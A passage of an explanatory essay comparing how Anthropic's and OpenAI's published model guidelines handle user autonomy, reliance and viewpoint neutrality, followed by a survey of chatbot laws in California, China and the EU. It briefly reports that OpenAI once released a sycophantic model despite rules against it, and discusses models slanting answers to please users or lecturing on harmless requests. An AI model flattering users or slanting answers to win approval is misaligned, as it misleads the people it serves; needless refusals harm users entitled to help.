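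Neither company defers to everything a user wants for herself. Both have rules against encouraging suicide and self-harm, and the rules apply whether or not the user has thought it over. Protecting her life regardless of her preference is the clearest substantive judgment either company makes about a user's own good.

In Anthropic's constitution for Claude, whether reliance is acceptable depends mostly on whether the user would endorse it on reflection. A programmer who asks for working code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can just write it. Someone who depends on Claude for emotional support may also want other people in her life, so Claude can support her while helping her find them. But the constitution also draws on common ideas of what it means to be good for someone, and treats flattery and encouraging isolation as corrosive. These two standards would lead to different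 conclusions about a person who, after careful thought, wants only Claude for company.

#### Tastes, opinions and pointless projects

OpenAI doesn't train its models to obey only the instructions that are good for society. It says that doing so would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level", and that it values people's autonomy and intellectual freedom. This is the argument from concentrated power again, made here by a company that holds such power. It is a good reason for restraint, although OpenAI still adjudicates some moral questions by setting its red lines.

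Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that users may ask ChatGPT to answer from a particular point of view, but it shouldn't choose one for them based on what they would probably like to hear. A user who has mentioned being a committed Democrat should still get both sides of a Supreme Court decision unless she asks for a partisan account.

This rule goes against what many users would reward. A slanted summary might well earn more thumbs-up from committed Democrats, but the model is supposed to withhold it until one of them asks. In effect, OpenAI lets the model act on a stated preference for a slanted answer but not on a predicted one. The distinction seems sound, because people who ask for one side know they are getting one side.

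Neither document gives a model any reason to refuse to help the retired man, and telling him there are better uses of his time would be a lecture he hadn't asked for. If he mentions being lonely, Anthropic's guidance would allow Claude to suggest a walking group, but Claude should still format the list.

#### Whether the models follow the rules

OpenAI concedes that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. A model can differ greatly from the rules written for it. In April 2025, OpenAI's rules already discouraged sycophancy when it released a sycophantic model. The disempowerment study can't be used to judge Anthropic's constitution, which came out a month after the conversations in the study took place.

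A written rule is still useful to outsiders. If ChatGPT gives the committed Democrat a slanted answer, she can cite the Spec and call the answer a fault. Without the rule, OpenAI could say it was giving her what she wanted.

### Where the law requires a judgment

Laws in three places now make part of the decision for companies. California's SB 243 has applied to companion chatbots since January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express thoughts of suicide, including referring them to crisis services, so their systems have to monitor what users say they want. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know are children to take a break. They can do this without assessing the conversation, so a child happily writing a story with a chatbot will get the reminder too.

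China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that regulators published in December 2025 went further than California's rules in addressing users' states of mind. It would have required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and to step in when either became extreme. To do this, providers would have had to monitor users' feelings closely, and a lonely man might reasonably prefer a chatbot that didn't monitor him.

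From 2 December 2026, the European Union will ban AI-generated intimate imagery made without the consent of the person shown. The ban would have affected Grok's users had it been in force earlier. It protects the person shown regardless of the user's motive.

None of these rules requires a company to decide whether a harmless preference is worth having. China comes closest, because it separately requires generative AI to conform to core socialist values. A provider there could in principle have to refuse a harmless request because the state disapproves of its purpose.
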